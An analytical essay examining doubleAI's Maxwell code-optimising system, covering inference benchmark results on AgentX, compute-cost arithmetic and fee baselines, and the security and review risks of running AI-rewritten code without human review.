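The server also stores its intermediate results for text it has already read, in a store called the KV cache, so when a conversation continues it has to read only the new part. The cache takes up a lot of memory if many users have long conversations. DeepSeek designed its model around this problem, and its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes several ways of compressing the cache. According to OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, the resulting cache is roughly a quarter the size of the previous Flash model's.

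A program called an inference engine decides which requests run together, divides up the cache and chooses the kernels. vLLM and SGLang are widely used free engines. SemiAnalysis' *Inference engine* notes that a better scheduler or a single merged kernel can raise output several-fold on the same chip. A twofold gain from software alone is therefore quite believable.

### Total output and each user's speed

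Once the chip has fetched the parameters, it can use them for many users in the same pass. Suppose each pass takes 8 milliseconds to fetch the parameters, plus 0.05 milliseconds per user, and produces one token for each user.

| Users | Time per pass | Tokens a second for each user | Tokens a second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.05 ms | 124 | 124 |
| 100 | 13 ms | 77 | 7,700 |
| 1,000 | 58 ms | 17 | 17,200 |

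Going from one user to a hundred multiplies total throughput by 62 and slows each user's responses by only 38%. Going from a hundred to a thousand is a much worse tradeoff, because total throughput little more than doubles while each user's speed falls to less than a quarter of what it was with a hundred users.

An operator can therefore make almost any server look good by choosing which of the two numbers to report. *The efficient frontier of LLM inference* (Kiely, 2026) distinguishes techniques that move a server along this curve from those that lift the whole curve. Changing the number of users per pass only moves the server along the curve. Faster kernels and speculative decoding can lift the curve because they save time at a given load. doubleAI claims that Maxwell's engine lifts the curve at every load the company tested.

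### AgentX, a benchmark based on coding agents

doubleAI measured the engine with AgentX, which the research firm SemiAnalysis launched in August 2026. Earlier benchmarks mostly sent separate requests of fixed length, such as 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, argued that this no longer resembles real traffic. A coding agent sends a request, runs a tool such as a test suite, adds the result to the conversation and sends it back. It may do this hundreds of times, and it may start further agents ("subagents") that work in parallel.

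AgentX replays 393 Claude Code sessions whose users agreed to be recorded. The median request contains 142,000 tokens and the median answer 444, according to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets*. To protect the users, SemiAnalysis replaces the original text with artificial text of the same length. It keeps the pauses for tools, the subagents, and the repeated passages that a server can read from its cache. Each test lasts an hour, after a warm-up that fills the cache.

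Quilici and colleagues report that servers can reuse over 95% of prompt text. If 5% of a 142,000-token request is new, the server still has to process 7,100 tokens before it can generate the first word of the answer.

In speculative decoding, a draft component might guess the artificial text unusually well or badly, so AgentX fixes the number of accepted guesses at a value measured separately for each model and method. Some noise is unavoidable, because a faster engine completes more requests in the hour and so handles a slightly different mix of them. SemiAnalysis finds this noise most noticeable when few agents are running.

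### The results against vLLM and SGLang

doubleAI's main measure is each user's speed over a complete answer, including the wait for the first token. If an answer of 444 tokens streams at 200 tokens a second after a wait of 0.2 seconds, it takes 2.42 seconds, or 183 tokens a second overall. After a wait of 1.5 seconds the overall speed falls to 119, although the streaming is just as fast. This is a sensible measure for agents, which usually can't do anything with half an answer.

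In its post of 11 November 2026, doubleAI reported these results on B200s:

| Agents at once | Maxwell's engine | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% faster for each user | Best published B200 setup |
| 8 | 32% faster for each user | Best published B200 setup |
| 16 | 28% faster for each user | Best published B200 setup |
| 128 | About 2× faster for each user, with more total output | vLLM |
| Each engine at its peak | 3× the output per GPU | vLLM |

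Nine out of ten requests reach the speeds in the first three rows. The gain at 128 agents is the most impressive because both sides of the trade-off improved at the same load.

The 3× figure needs more careful reading because it compares each engine's highest output, at whatever load produced it. doubleAI also reported a smaller lead in peak output over the strongest competitor, with nearly twice the output per GPU of any published B200 run. Both figures can be true if another engine, presumably SGLang, had a peak about 1.5 times vLLM's.

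With 1,024 agents, Maxwell's engine produced nearly 5,000 tokens a second per GPU while streaming about 40 tokens a second to each agent. These numbers are consistent if the test used four GPUs, the number doubleAI used for its optimisation. Four GPUs would produce almost 20,000 tokens a second, or an average of about 20 per agent. Agents would then be receiving text about half the time, and running tools or waiting for an answer to start the rest of the time.

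The 5,000 figure is not comparable with figures for "total" tokens, which include the prompts. vLLM (2026) achieved up to 130,000 total tokens a second per GPU with the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but most of the prompt tokens came from the cache.

The published vLLM and SGLang results on B200s stop at 128 and 256 agents. According to doubleAI, both engines crash at higher loads. This gives Maxwell an advantage for anyone who needs to serve 1,000 agents on one machine today, but a crash often comes from a setting or a bug that the engine's developers can fix.

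### Where the time may have gone

Much of the gain under load comes from a shorter wait before an answer starts. With up to 128 agents, Maxwell's engine returned the first token within about 0.2 seconds for nine out of ten requests. vLLM and SGLang could take more than a second under load.

Each token needs roughly two operations for every parameter in use, so reading 7,100 new tokens takes about 230 trillion operations, not counting attention over the earlier conversation. Four B200s working at full speed could do this in less than a twentieth of a second, so most of a one-second wait is probably spent queued behind other agents' requests.

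This suggests that Maxwell improved the engine's scheduling as well as its kernels, and doubleAI does describe the target as an entire serving stack. A scheduler can let new prompts in sooner, but each one delays the answers already in progress, so the best policy depends on the load. If scheduling accounts for much of the gain, vLLM's developers could copy the idea more easily than specialised kernels.

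The baselines were also general-purpose, whereas Maxwell's engine came from a search aimed at one model on one type of chip. Quilici and colleagues wrote that their tests mostly follow the public setup guides for vLLM and SGLang, so that the results match what ordinary customers get. A customer who would otherwise install vLLM from its guide should expect a gain like doubleAI's, but a company with its own team of specialists might not.

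Some strong engines are missing from the comparison. DeepSeek released part of its own engine, DeepInfer, on 20 October. *DeepInfer* (2026) reports that the engine supports the B200 but that DeepSeek kept back the parts needed for a live service, including the cache system and load balancing between copies of the model, so AgentX can't readily test it. Hosting companies also tune their own engines. *How to serve trillions of tokens for trillion-parameter coding agents* (Cai, Frye and colleagues, 2026) describes such work at the cloud company Modal. doubleAI's phrase "fastest known" can therefore only mean faster than what others have published.

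### The hardware limit

For each load, doubleAI estimated the most output a B200 could produce, a limit called the "roofline", from its memory speed, its arithmetic speed and the time agents spend on tools. Maxwell's engine came within about 10% of this limit from 64 to 256 agents, and matched it at 64.

This is less conclusive than it sounds, because the time an agent spends on tools can hide a slow server. Suppose an agent spends 8 seconds of each turn on tools and the fastest possible server would answer in 1 second. A server that takes 2 seconds completes a turn every 10 seconds instead of every 9, so it reaches 90% of the maximum output while taking twice as long to answer. doubleAI points out that agents typically spend much of their time waiting for the model, so the real effect is probably smaller than in this example. Still, a server within 10% of the maximum output can be more than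 10% slower than the fastest possible server.

The estimate is also doubleAI's own. Real engines lose some time to communication between chips and to starting kernels, so if an engine exactly matches its estimated limit, that limit may be slightly too low. doubleAI says the engine is also close to the hardware maximum with a handful of agents, but the 10% figure covers only 64 to 256 agents.

### The comparison with the GB300

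doubleAI gave its post the title "GB300 speed on B200 hardware". The GB300 is a newer and stronger Nvidia chip, and Maxwell's engine on B200s beat every GB300 result for this model that doubleAI considered comparable. To count as comparable, a run had to appear on SemiAnalysis' public site and use no more than four GPUs.

Comparing equal numbers of chips is reasonable, but it leaves out the setups in which the GB300 does best. Nvidia sells the GB300 in racks that link 72 GPUs, and large models benefit from spreading over many of them. When SemiAnalysis tested the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro on racks of GB300s and of the earlier GB200s, the GB300s produced up to 2.83 times as much output. Each GB300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, compared with the GB200's 192, which allowed a wider arrangement that didn't fit on the older rack. doubleAI's result is good evidence that software can make up for an older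 chip in a small installation, but it doesn't show how a full rack would compare.

Throughput per GPU also depends on which GPUs are counted. Many operators use some GPUs only for processing prompts and others only for generating answers. Artificial Analysis' *Inference Serving Configurations* lists one setup for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips, with four GPUs for each job. If such a setup produced 16,000 tokens a second, that would be 2,000 per GPU counting all eight, or 4,000 counting only the four that generate answers.

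SemiAnalysis' site uses the second method for split setups, and doubleAI uses the first. According to doubleAI, this makes the site's figures for these runs 1.4 to 2.5 times higher, so a GB300 run may appear well above its place on doubleAI's chart. Both methods are useful, and *A Pragmatic Take on Inference Disaggregation* reports separate figures for the reading and the writing GPUs. doubleAI's method is better for a customer who has to pay for all the GPUs.

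Results for this model are also changing quickly. Three days before doubleAI's post, EconoTimes' *Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026) reported that speed for a single agent on a GB300 rack, up 42% from 596 on the same rack about a month earlier. That gain is larger than Maxwell's 31% lead for a single agent on B200s, so a lead of that size may not last long. The GB300 is also no longer Nvidia's best hardware. Nvidia reports that Vera Rubin delivers up to 30 times the GB300's output per megawatt on one AgentX workload.

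### One engine for every load

doubleAI's charts understate Maxwell's advantage in one respect. Developers tune each published AgentX setup for one load, and the vLLM and SGLang lines on the charts join the best points from several setups, so no single server matches a whole line. A company with eight agents at night and 200 at noon would have to keep changing setups or accept poor results for part of the day. doubleAI presents Maxwell's engine as adapting to the load, so its advantage over any fixed setup should be larger than the charts show.

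Such an engine could still be switching between versions prepared in advance. The company's wording suggests this, since doubleAI says it set Maxwell to optimise the serving of this model and Maxwell "produced" the result. The benchmark doesn't test whether Maxwell can rewrite a server that is already handling customer requests.

### Whether the answers stayed the same

doubleAI's promise to prove every improvement ought to cover this engine too. But the company doesn't mention a proof when it presents the engine's speeds, and proving an entire engine correct would be much harder than proving one kernel.

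Even defining the right answer is difficult here. An ordinary engine may add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests share a pass, so the same question can get slightly different scores for the next token, and occasionally a different answer. DeepInfer has a mode in which a request's results don't depend on the other requests in the pass. If the original engine lacks such a mode, a verifier can't check the new one against a single exact answer. It could instead prove each kernel equivalent for a given group of requests, and prove separately that the scheduler never loses a request or mixes up two users' caches.

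AgentX can't measure whether answers are good, because its prompts are artificial. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX industry impact* describes a fault that a benchmark of output alone would have scored as "a fast, confident, wrong answer". Quilici and colleagues add a separate accuracy check to every result on their site, but doubleAI's post presents its own measurements, and it isn't clear that they went through the same check. A result on AA-AgentPerf, a rival benchmark run by Artificial Analysis, would be more convincing, because it includes an accuracy test to prevent anyone from gaining speed by lowering quality.

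doubleAI announced in November that the engine was coming to OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes each request to one of several companies hosting the same model. Anyone could then send the same coding tasks to doubleAI and to another host, and compare the answers and waiting times.

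## How much a speed-up takes off the compute bill

Companies that rent GPUs by the hour care about speed-ups mainly because of the bill. If the cost is proportional to the running time, a program that runs S times faster costs 1/S as much, so

saving = 1 − 1/S

A 2× speed-up saves 50% of the compute bill, and the 1.87× that Maxwell achieved on LTX's video generator saves about 47%. Further speed-ups save less and less. On a $1 million bill, doubling the original speed saves $500,000, while going from 19× to 38× saves only $26,000 more. The unexplained gap between 4.25× and 4.5× for AI kernels changes the saving by just over one percentage point.

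A modest speed-up can greatly affect profit. Zeev Farbman of LTX told The Wall Street Journal, as Constantin reported, "Halving the GPU time immediately translates to your serving costs, your margins." LTX's 4K clip originally took 250 seconds on two B200s, or 500 GPU-seconds. At a hypothetical $5 per GPU-hour, that costs 69 cents, which Maxwell cuts to 37. If LTX sold the clip for a dollar, it would have 63 cents left instead of 31, before doubleAI's fee and other costs.

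### The customer that saved 67%

doubleAI also told The Wall Street Journal that it had cut one early customer's compute costs by 67%. If the costs fell in line with running time, the speed-up was 1/0.33, or about 3×.

Constantin doesn't say what kind of program Maxwell sped up for this customer, and WATTBA's *AI-model Maxwell maakt bestaande software sneller terwijl die draait* ("AI model Maxwell makes existing software faster while it runs"), a Dutch news report, adds only that the customer's name is unknown. The headline of Ma's Korean report presents the 67% as a cut in GPU costs, but the claim Constantin reported covers compute costs in general, for one customer.

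A 1.87× speed-up, the 4K result for LTX, would cut the bill by at most 47%, so it can't account for the 67% saving. doubleAI's other speed-ups include 4.25× for AI kernels and 38× for data pipelines. To save 67% at those rates, kernels would have to make up about 88% of the customer's bill, or pipelines about 69%. A company with heavy data processing therefore seems a slightly better fit, though this is a guess. The customer may also have moved to cheaper machines once its program needed less power, in which case the speed-up accounts for only part of the saving. Since doubleAI chose which early customer to mention, other customers will probably save less.

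### Amdahl's law

The calculation of those shares uses Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. The earlier formula for replacing a single routine is one form of the law. For costs there is a simpler one:

saving = p · (1 − 1/s)

where p is the share of the bill that the improved part accounts for and s is that part's speed-up.

Suppose kernels take 60 of a program's 100 seconds and become 4.25 times faster. They now take 14 seconds and the rest of the program still takes 40, so it finishes in 54. It runs 1.85 times faster and the bill falls by 46%, whereas it would fall by 76% if the whole program ran 4.25 times faster. Even if the kernels took no time, the other 40 seconds would remain, so the program could never run more than 2.5 times faster.

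Nexithon Technologies' *Turba Labs Wants to Double AI Compute* (2026) gives a similar example for programs that run on several chips. If each step spends 60 milliseconds on arithmetic and 40 on communication between chips, doubling the speed of the arithmetic shortens the step to 70 milliseconds, a 1.43× speed-up and a 30% saving.

Amdahl's law is the main reason to give more weight to doubleAI's results for whole programs than to its kernel figures. The LTX measurement covers the complete pipeline, so it includes the parts that Maxwell couldn't improve. The 4.25× kernel figure leaves those parts out, so a customer can't use it to estimate savings without knowing how much of its compute bill goes on kernels.

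### When the bill doesn't follow running time

Many companies reserve machines for a year or more. If a company has reserved 100 GPUs and Maxwell halves the work, it still pays for all 100 until the contract ends. It saves money earlier only if it has other work for the 50 spare GPUs or can let someone else use them, which was quite likely in autumn 2026. According to SemiAnalysis figures that WATTBA cited, the price of a widely used Nvidia chip on a one-year contract had risen 60% in twelve months, so a growing company could save a good deal by renting fewer additional chips.

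Idle capacity can also limit the savings. A server for a large language model needs enough GPUs to hold the model's parameters, however few people use it. If a model fills four GPUs that are busy for only a tenth of the day, a threefold speed-up gives users faster answers, but the company still needs all four GPUs and its bill stays the same. On a service with hundreds of GPUs, the same speed-up could let the operator switch off most of them.

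Programs also wait for data. Suppose a data pipeline takes 100 minutes, 40 of them spent waiting for storage. If Maxwell makes the other 60 minutes of work 38 times faster, the pipeline still takes almost 42 minutes, a speed-up of 2.4×. The company usually pays for the processor during the wait. Turba Labs, the start-up in Nexithon Technologies' article, has raised $52 million on the argument that such waste matters more than the number of chips. Its examples are chips waiting on memory and communication, and spare capacity in one pool while jobs queue in another. Faster kernels don't fix the queues or the waits for communication between chips.

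A company that buys answers from an AI provider by the token doesn't pay for running time. If Maxwell speeds up the provider's servers, the provider saves money, and its customers save only if it lowers its prices. Globes reported doubleAI's claim that its approach saves tokens as well as GPUs, but didn't explain how.

Finally, people may use more of something when it gets cheaper, as the economist William Stanley Jevons observed with coal in 1865. If LTX halved its prices and its users then made twice as many clips, its GPU bill would rise by about 7%, even at 1.87 times the speed, though LTX might still be very happy with that result.

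### Paying doubleAI a share of the savings

doubleAI intends its fee to be a percentage of whatever Maxwell takes off each customer's compute bill. Shashua didn't disclose the percentage at the launch, according to Constantin.

The following figures are invented. A company has a compute bill of $1 million, Maxwell reduces it by 67%, and doubleAI takes 30% of the saving. The bill falls to $330,000 and the fee is 30% of $670,000, or $201,000, so the company has $531,000 to pay. Its net saving is 47%, about what a 1.9× speed-up would give without a fee. With the same bill and the same 30% share, other speed-ups would work out like this:

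| Speed-up | Compute bill | Fee | Total to pay | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | $500,000 | $150,000 | $650,000 | 35% |
| 3.03× (the 67% case) | $330,000 | $201,000 | $531,000 | 47% |
| 5× | $200,000 | $240,000 | $440,000 | 56% |
| 38× | $26,000 | $292,000 | $318,000 | 68% |

The plan appeals to customers because they pay nothing if they save nothing. doubleAI takes the risk that its search fails, which probably makes small customers unattractive. A $10,000 bill would bring doubleAI about $2,000 at a 67% saving, and searching for faster code costs money.

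The fee is hard to justify for very large speed-ups. At 38×, it is eleven times the remaining compute bill, so the customer has a strong reason to look for another way to get the same code. doubleAI may have to cap the fee or lower the percentage in such cases.

### Choosing the baseline

Once Maxwell is running, nobody sees what the original program would have cost. The contract has to specify how to estimate that cost, and different methods can give very different fees.

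The simplest baseline is last year's bill, but it misstates the saving when the amount of work changes. Suppose the company in the invented example doubles its output. Its compute bill with Maxwell rises to $660,000, which is $340,000 less than last year's $1 million, so the fee is $102,000. The original code would have cost $2 million for the same output, which makes the saving $1.34 million and the fee $402,000. A baseline per unit of work, such as the cost per clip, is fairer to doubleAI and easier to check.

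Dollars are a poor unit for the baseline because GPU prices change so much. In *What It Actually Costs to Run Intelligence at Scale*, a panel discussion published by the data-storage company WEKA, one speaker put the daily volatility of on-demand GPU prices at 20% to 30% and estimated that the largest cloud companies charge two to three times as much as other clouds. A customer could therefore save up to 67% just by moving to a cheaper provider, and doubleAI shouldn't get a share of that. Counting GPU-hours and multiplying them by the current price would avoid the problem.

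A customer that upgrades its hardware needs a new baseline, since GPU-hours on different chips aren't comparable. The upgrade might save very little by itself. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* found that B200 and B300 chips running vLLM performed about equally well for their total cost of ownership, which includes buying and running the hardware. Maxwell might also need to run another search to fit the code to the new chip.

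The customer's own programmers can also make the original faster. If they remove a slow step and the baseline stays fixed, the company pays doubleAI for its own staff's work. Maxwell could avoid this by running the current original on a small sample of calls and timing both versions, since it has to keep the original as a fallback anyway. With a threefold speed-up, running 1% of the work on the original code would add only about 2% to the bill. This method suits routines that run many times a second, but an operator would need a second server to test a complete inference engine this way.

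Competing software is the hardest case, because the customer's old program doesn't show what else the customer could have installed. In doubleAI's own November results, Maxwell's engine had three times vLLM's peak output per GPU, but less than twice that of the best published B200 run. For an operator that always runs at peak load, the saving is 67% compared with vLLM and just under 50% compared with the best alternative. If the compute bill with Maxwell is $330,000 and the fee is 30% of the saving, the customer would pay $201,000 when the baseline is vLLM and about $99,000 when it is the best alternative.

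The best alternative can also change during a contract. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes TileRT, an engine that compiles all the steps for generating a token into one continuously running kernel. On a single B200 server running the model GLM-5, it reached up to 500 tokens a second per user, about three times as fast as a rack of GB300s with conventional engines. At equal cost per token, it was up to twice as fast as conventional engines. If such an engine reduced the customer's bill to $450,000, switching to it would be cheaper than paying $531,000 for Maxwell. A customer should therefore want either a short contract or a baseline that doubleAI and the customer update every few months to reflect freely available software.

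### Rewriting the source code once

The obvious alternative to Maxwell is to have a general coding agent speed up the source code and keep the result. Woolf (2026), in *Writing Rust code that's faster than state-of-the-art libraries*, described doing this over several months with successive AI models. The cumulative speed-ups ranged from 2× to 20×, depending on the type of program, which would cut the compute bill for that code by 50% to 95%.

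Woolf, a data scientist, started with UMAP, a method for reducing data with hundreds of dimensions to a few so that people can plot it. The agent wrote it from scratch in Rust, a fast compiled language that Python programs can call. Woolf asked for tests on several sizes of data, up to 100,000 rows of 768 numbers, because a change that helps with small inputs may not help with large ones. When told to make the code "as fast as it can be", the agent adjusted a few settings and stopped. Woolf then told it to measure a fixed baseline and make the code at least 1.2 times faster on every benchmark, without tampering with the benchmarks. This worked much better, and the agent kept going after reaching the target. Woolf also ruled out Rust's "unsafe" code, which the compiler can't fully check for memory errors. This restriction may have made the code slower than it could have been.

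Mature code is a harder test, since experts have already spent years on it. *A summer of AI optimization* (Lemire, 2026) discusses AI optimisation of such libraries, including simdjson, which reads JSON data files, and fast_float, which the browser project Chromium uses to read numbers. When a maintainer speeds up one of these libraries, everyone who installs the update gets the faster code for free, including Maxwell's potential customers, so Maxwell has less left to save them.

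Big companies can also make similar savings by rewriting their own services. When Anthropic moved its Messages API from Python to Rust, processor use fell by 70%, slightly more than doubleAI's best reported saving. However, checking the new version took a lot of work.

In the invented example, a coding agent that matched Maxwell's 67% saving would spare the company the $201,000 annual fee. If the rewrite cost $60,000, including reviewers' time, the company would pay $390,000 in the first year and $330,000 in the second. If the agent achieved only a 2× speed-up, the company would pay $560,000 and then $500,000, so Maxwell would be cheaper in the first year and slightly more expensive after that. Maxwell's price therefore makes sense mainly where its code is clearly faster than what a coding agent can produce, or where the customer can't easily change the source.

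The cost of rewriting code is falling quickly. One engineer, Luu, gives a rough estimate that tricky optimisations now cost a thousandth of what they did when specialists wrote them by hand. But Luu warns that agents told simply to optimise often make serious mistakes, which a person has to catch. Maxwell's proofs would be worth paying for if they removed the need for that checking.

The two approaches can be combined, since Maxwell sped up LTX's pipeline even though it was already optimised. An agent can also make changes that a system limited to equivalent replacements would probably miss. For example, Luu points out that the sensible way to speed up repeated text searches is to build an index, as a search engine does, rather than compile each search into faster machine code.

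### Where continual adaptation can add something

A one-time rewrite should capture most of the gain for a job that hardly changes. If a company processes the same kind of table every night on the same type of machine, its agent can measure the data, write the fast version and leave it unchanged.

Continual adaptation helps more when the best version of the code depends on conditions that keep changing. The load on a language-model server, for example, varies through the day. But an agent could write a version for each load and a line of code that chooses between them, so Maxwell has a real advantage only when there are more conditions than a programmer can foresee. A database company with thousands of customers might have that many, since each customer stores different data and runs different queries. So might a software vendor whose program runs on hardware the vendor has never tested.

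How often the data changes also matters. Luu spent about two minutes setting an agent to work on fitting a search engine to a personal history of searches. After one pass, the engine was 2% faster than the standard tool on searches the agent hadn't seen. A company could repeat this every month at little cost. Maxwell would do better only if the data changed more than once a month, but not so often that each new version of the code became outdated before it had saved as much time as the warm-up took.

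## The risks of running code that no person has reviewed

Maxwell's customers give up some of the checks that software teams normally rely on, and an equivalence proof replaces only part of them.

### What review, tests and staged release catch

Before a change reaches every customer, a colleague usually reads it and automated tests run it on chosen inputs. The team then begins a staged release, installing the change on a few servers and watching them for a while.

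A good reviewer knows what a change is for and how the rest of the program works. Foojay's *One Does Not Simply Vibe-Code My Executor* (2026) describes a coding assistant that had to add a feature to the execution engine of an open-source orchestrator, a program that schedules and runs jobs. After three pull requests (proposed changes), the assistant's code was plausible but still wrong.

Maxwell's task is easier than adding features because the original code defines the right answer. A proof that a rewritten routine returns the same results as the original can replace most of the reading and testing needed to check those results, and it should be more reliable than either on rare inputs. Tests can miss errors. Dias, which rewrites pandas code, had been tested by its developers on 20 notebooks. *PandasBench* (2025) tried it on 102 and found incorrect rewrites that earlier work had not observed.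 Martínez and Sorensen, in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, point out that the correctness of such kernels has received relatively little attention, even as they become faster and more complex.

A proof can't replace a staged release, which also catches faults that nobody thought to look for. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers all at once, and about 8.5 million of them crashed. A bug in an automatic validator had let the update pass. Google has a tool that can prove that an AI's rewrite of a policy matches the original when the policy is written in CEL, a small language for rules such as who may access a file. Even for CEL, Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) recommends using proofs and tests together.

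*Coding is NOT solved* (Ewerlöf, 2026) accepts unread code only for prototypes, personal software and cyberattacks, which excludes a company's live service. But its argument is about source code, and hardly anyone reads the machine code that compilers produce. People trust compilers largely because thousands of companies use the same ones and report their faults. A routine that Maxwell has fitted to one customer's data might run on a single server, so nobody else would find its faults.

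### What a proof of equivalence leaves out

An equivalent version keeps the original's bugs. If an invoicing program rounds tax the wrong way, Maxwell's faster version should round it the same way. This is the right policy for an optimiser, since other programs may depend on the error, but a proof of equivalence doesn't show that the original program was correct.

The same applies to many security holes. *subversion resistance for free from formal verification*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a proof of what a program does can also rule out code injection. Suppose a proof shows that a routine returns a sorted list for every input. If some input let attackers run their own code, they could make the routine return an unsorted list, which would contradict the proof. By this argument, Maxwell can't add such a hole to a sound routine, provided the proof covers the actual machine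 code and every input the routine can receive. If the original has a hole, the faster version may well keep it.

A more serious gap is that a verifier that considers only results ignores timing. Suppose a server checks a secret key of 16 hexadecimal digits, and its programmer deliberately made it compare all 16 even after a mismatch. A faster version stops at the first wrong digit. Both versions accept exactly the same keys, so the verifier would approve the change. But attackers can now try each value for the first digit until the server takes slightly longer, which suggests that the digit is correct, and then find the next one in the same way. They need at most 16 × 16 = 256 guesses instead of up to 16^16, about 18 billion billion, though they have to repeat each guess many times to average out the noise.

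Ordinary compilers sometimes undo this precaution too, which is one reason cryptographers write some routines directly in machine instructions. A verifier could require that the running time not depend on secret data, but someone would have to specify which data are secret.

A proof that covers only results also allows a replacement that is usually fast but occasionally extremely slow. Suppose the original sorts a million numbers in about 20 million steps, whatever their order. A replacement might take half as many steps on typical lists but 500 billion on a few unusual ones. An attacker could tie up the server by sending those lists. A replacement can also use too much memory. If it stores 6 gigabytes of intermediate results on a 16-gigabyte server that already uses 12, the program will probably crash, even though the proof is correct for every run that finishes.

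Faster code can also cause problems in the systems it connects to. A data pipeline that suddenly runs 38 times faster may send 38 times as many requests a second to a database that can't handle them.

### The components a customer has to trust

Even a perfect proof method depends on software that may contain mistakes. The verifier matters most, because one bug in it could affect every customer. In 2020, Dominik Winterer, Chengyu Zhang and Zhendong Su reported that a year of testing two leading solvers, Z3 and CVC4, had found 819 bugs that the solvers' developers confirmed. Many were crashes, which are harmless here, but some made the solver give a wrong answer. A solver can reduce this risk by writing out its proof for a much smaller program to check.

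Linux's eBPF system is a close precedent for Maxwell's design. It lets programs load small pieces of code into the core of the running operating system after a verifier has checked that each piece is safe. In 2020 a researcher showed that the verifier miscalculated the values that certain 32-bit operations could produce, so it accepted code that could read and overwrite memory outside its limits. That was enough to take over the computer. Many versions of Linux now let only administrators load such code.

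The verifier also needs an accurate model of the original program and the processor. category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* (2026) describes a proof that the users of a blockchain can always pay their transaction fees. A user who couldn't pay would have halted the chain. The proof took four person-weeks, but it covered only a model of the balance checks. The real code could still have been wrong until the developers later proved that the C++ function that carries out the checks matches the model.

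Ma reported that doubleAI had built a formal model of the whole Python language, so that it could prove that results match in every scenario. This would be a considerable achievement, because Python programs often depend on details of the interpreter. For example, in the standard interpreter two variables that both hold 256 refer to the same object in memory, while two that hold 257 may not, and a program can test for this. pandas and similar libraries also contain compiled code, which a model of Python alone doesn't cover.

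The guard and the component that installs new code are much smaller, but they have to be right every time. The installer, for example, must put the code at the right address and make sure no thread runs it before it is fully written. On Arm processors, it must also clear old instructions from the cache, or the chip may keep running them.

The risk also depends on where the verifier runs. If it runs on the customer's machine, an attacker who broke into doubleAI's servers would still need a valid proof for any harmful code they sent out. If it runs on doubleAI's servers, the customer has to trust those servers and the connection to them.

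### Writable and executable memory

Attackers often try to get a program to store their data and then run that data as code. Operating systems make this harder with a rule called W^X, which allows memory to be writable or executable, but not both at once.

Just-in-time compilers have trouble following this rule because they have to write code and then run it. Since 2016, Firefox has handled this by making a block of memory writable, writing the code, and then switching the block to executable. An attacker may still be able to alter the code just before the switch. Putting the compiler in a separate process is safer because the program itself then never has permission to write code.

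Web browsers are an example of these risks. Microsoft's Edge team reported in 2021 that about 45% of the vulnerabilities recorded since 2019 in V8, the JavaScript engine of Chrome and Edge, involved its just-in-time compiler. The team also cited an analysis by Mozilla, which makes Firefox, in which more than half of the Chrome exploits found in real attacks used a bug in that compiler. Edge now offers a security mode that turns the compiler off on unfamiliar sites.

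These figures probably overstate the risk for Maxwell. Browsers run scripts from strangers, while doubleAI's customers mostly run their own programs. Many of the browser bugs also occur because the compiler wrongly concludes that an index can never go past the end of a list and removes the check to optimise the code. A malicious script then supplies an index that does. An equivalence proof that covers memory access should catch this kind of mistake. However, a program that is allowed to create executable memory is still a better target, because an attacker who finds another vulnerability can use that permission.

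### Signatures, crash reports and repeatable results

Software companies sign their programs so that a computer can confirm that nobody has altered the files. Maxwell doesn't change the files, so the signature stays valid, but it doesn't cover the new code in memory. iPhones don't let ordinary apps run unsigned machine code. On servers, security software may raise an alarm about executable memory that doesn't come from a file, because malware can also run this way. A customer might have to make an exception for Maxwell, which could also hide malware in the same program.

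Crash reports become harder to read when code is rewritten during a run. They list memory addresses, and developers use a separate file to match each address to a line of source code. That file has no entries for the new code. Just-in-time compilers can produce a map for the code they generate, but if an AI has changed the algorithm, the point of the crash may not correspond to any line of the source. Maxwell could at least record which original routine the new code replaced.

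Results may also stop being exactly repeatable if doubleAI's definition of equivalence allows rounding differences. The same script could give slightly different totals for the same data on Monday and Tuesday if Maxwell swapped in the new version a few seconds earlier on Tuesday. An auditor who needed to reproduce Monday's total would have to know which version handled each part of the data.

### What Maxwell can see of customers' data

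Globes reported that the data flowing through the system help to generate Maxwell's instructions, so Maxwell must have access to some of those data. It may record only their sizes and types, but software that works inside a program can usually read whatever the program can, including any medical records and passwords.

The faster code can contain customer data too. If a bank's program has used the same interest rate all year, a specialised version might have that rate written into it. doubleAI would receive the rate if it collected that version for reuse elsewhere. The customer's program itself may also be a trade secret.

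doubleAI's product page doesn't explain what leaves a customer's machine. Its cookie notice concerns only visitors to the website. Before installing Maxwell, a customer should check the terms of use and privacy policy to find out whether the search takes place on doubleAI's servers, whether the company keeps copies of code or data, and whether it may train its models on them.

The *Service Terms of Use* of Thinking Machines, another AI company, give it a limited licence to use, host and copy customers' datasets "as needed to provide the Services" and to comply with the law. If doubleAI used the same phrase, it could perhaps argue that improving Maxwell with one customer's data was part of providing the service to all its customers. Customers with sensitive data would want a narrower clause, or a version of Maxwell that works offline.

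### Logs, limits and a way back

doubleAI's main answers to the risk of wrong results are the proof, the separate verifier and the guard. On its product page, the company doesn't mention a log of changes, a switch that turns Maxwell off, or a way to exclude particular routines. Customers in the early access programme may already have these. They are ordinary safeguards, and none would be hard to add.

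A useful log would record both versions of the code, the guard, the statement the verifier proved and the time of the swap. An engineer could then replay a failure with the same code. The operator could also run each new version on one server for a day before running it on the others, watching memory use and response times as well as errors.

Preventing Maxwell from changing the routines where timing leaks are most dangerous, such as password checks and encryption, would reduce the speed-up only slightly. Suppose Maxwell could make every part of a program three times faster, and these routines take 1% of the running time. Leaving them alone would reduce the overall speed-up from 3× to 1/(0.01 + 0.99/3), or 2.94×.

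A switch back to the original code is easy to build because that code is still there, but it can become difficult to use. If a company cuts its servers from 300 to 100 after a threefold speed-up, the original code will need all 300 again. A company that wants to be able to switch back has to keep some spare capacity or be able to rent it quickly, which reduces the saving.

### Changing a neural network while it learns

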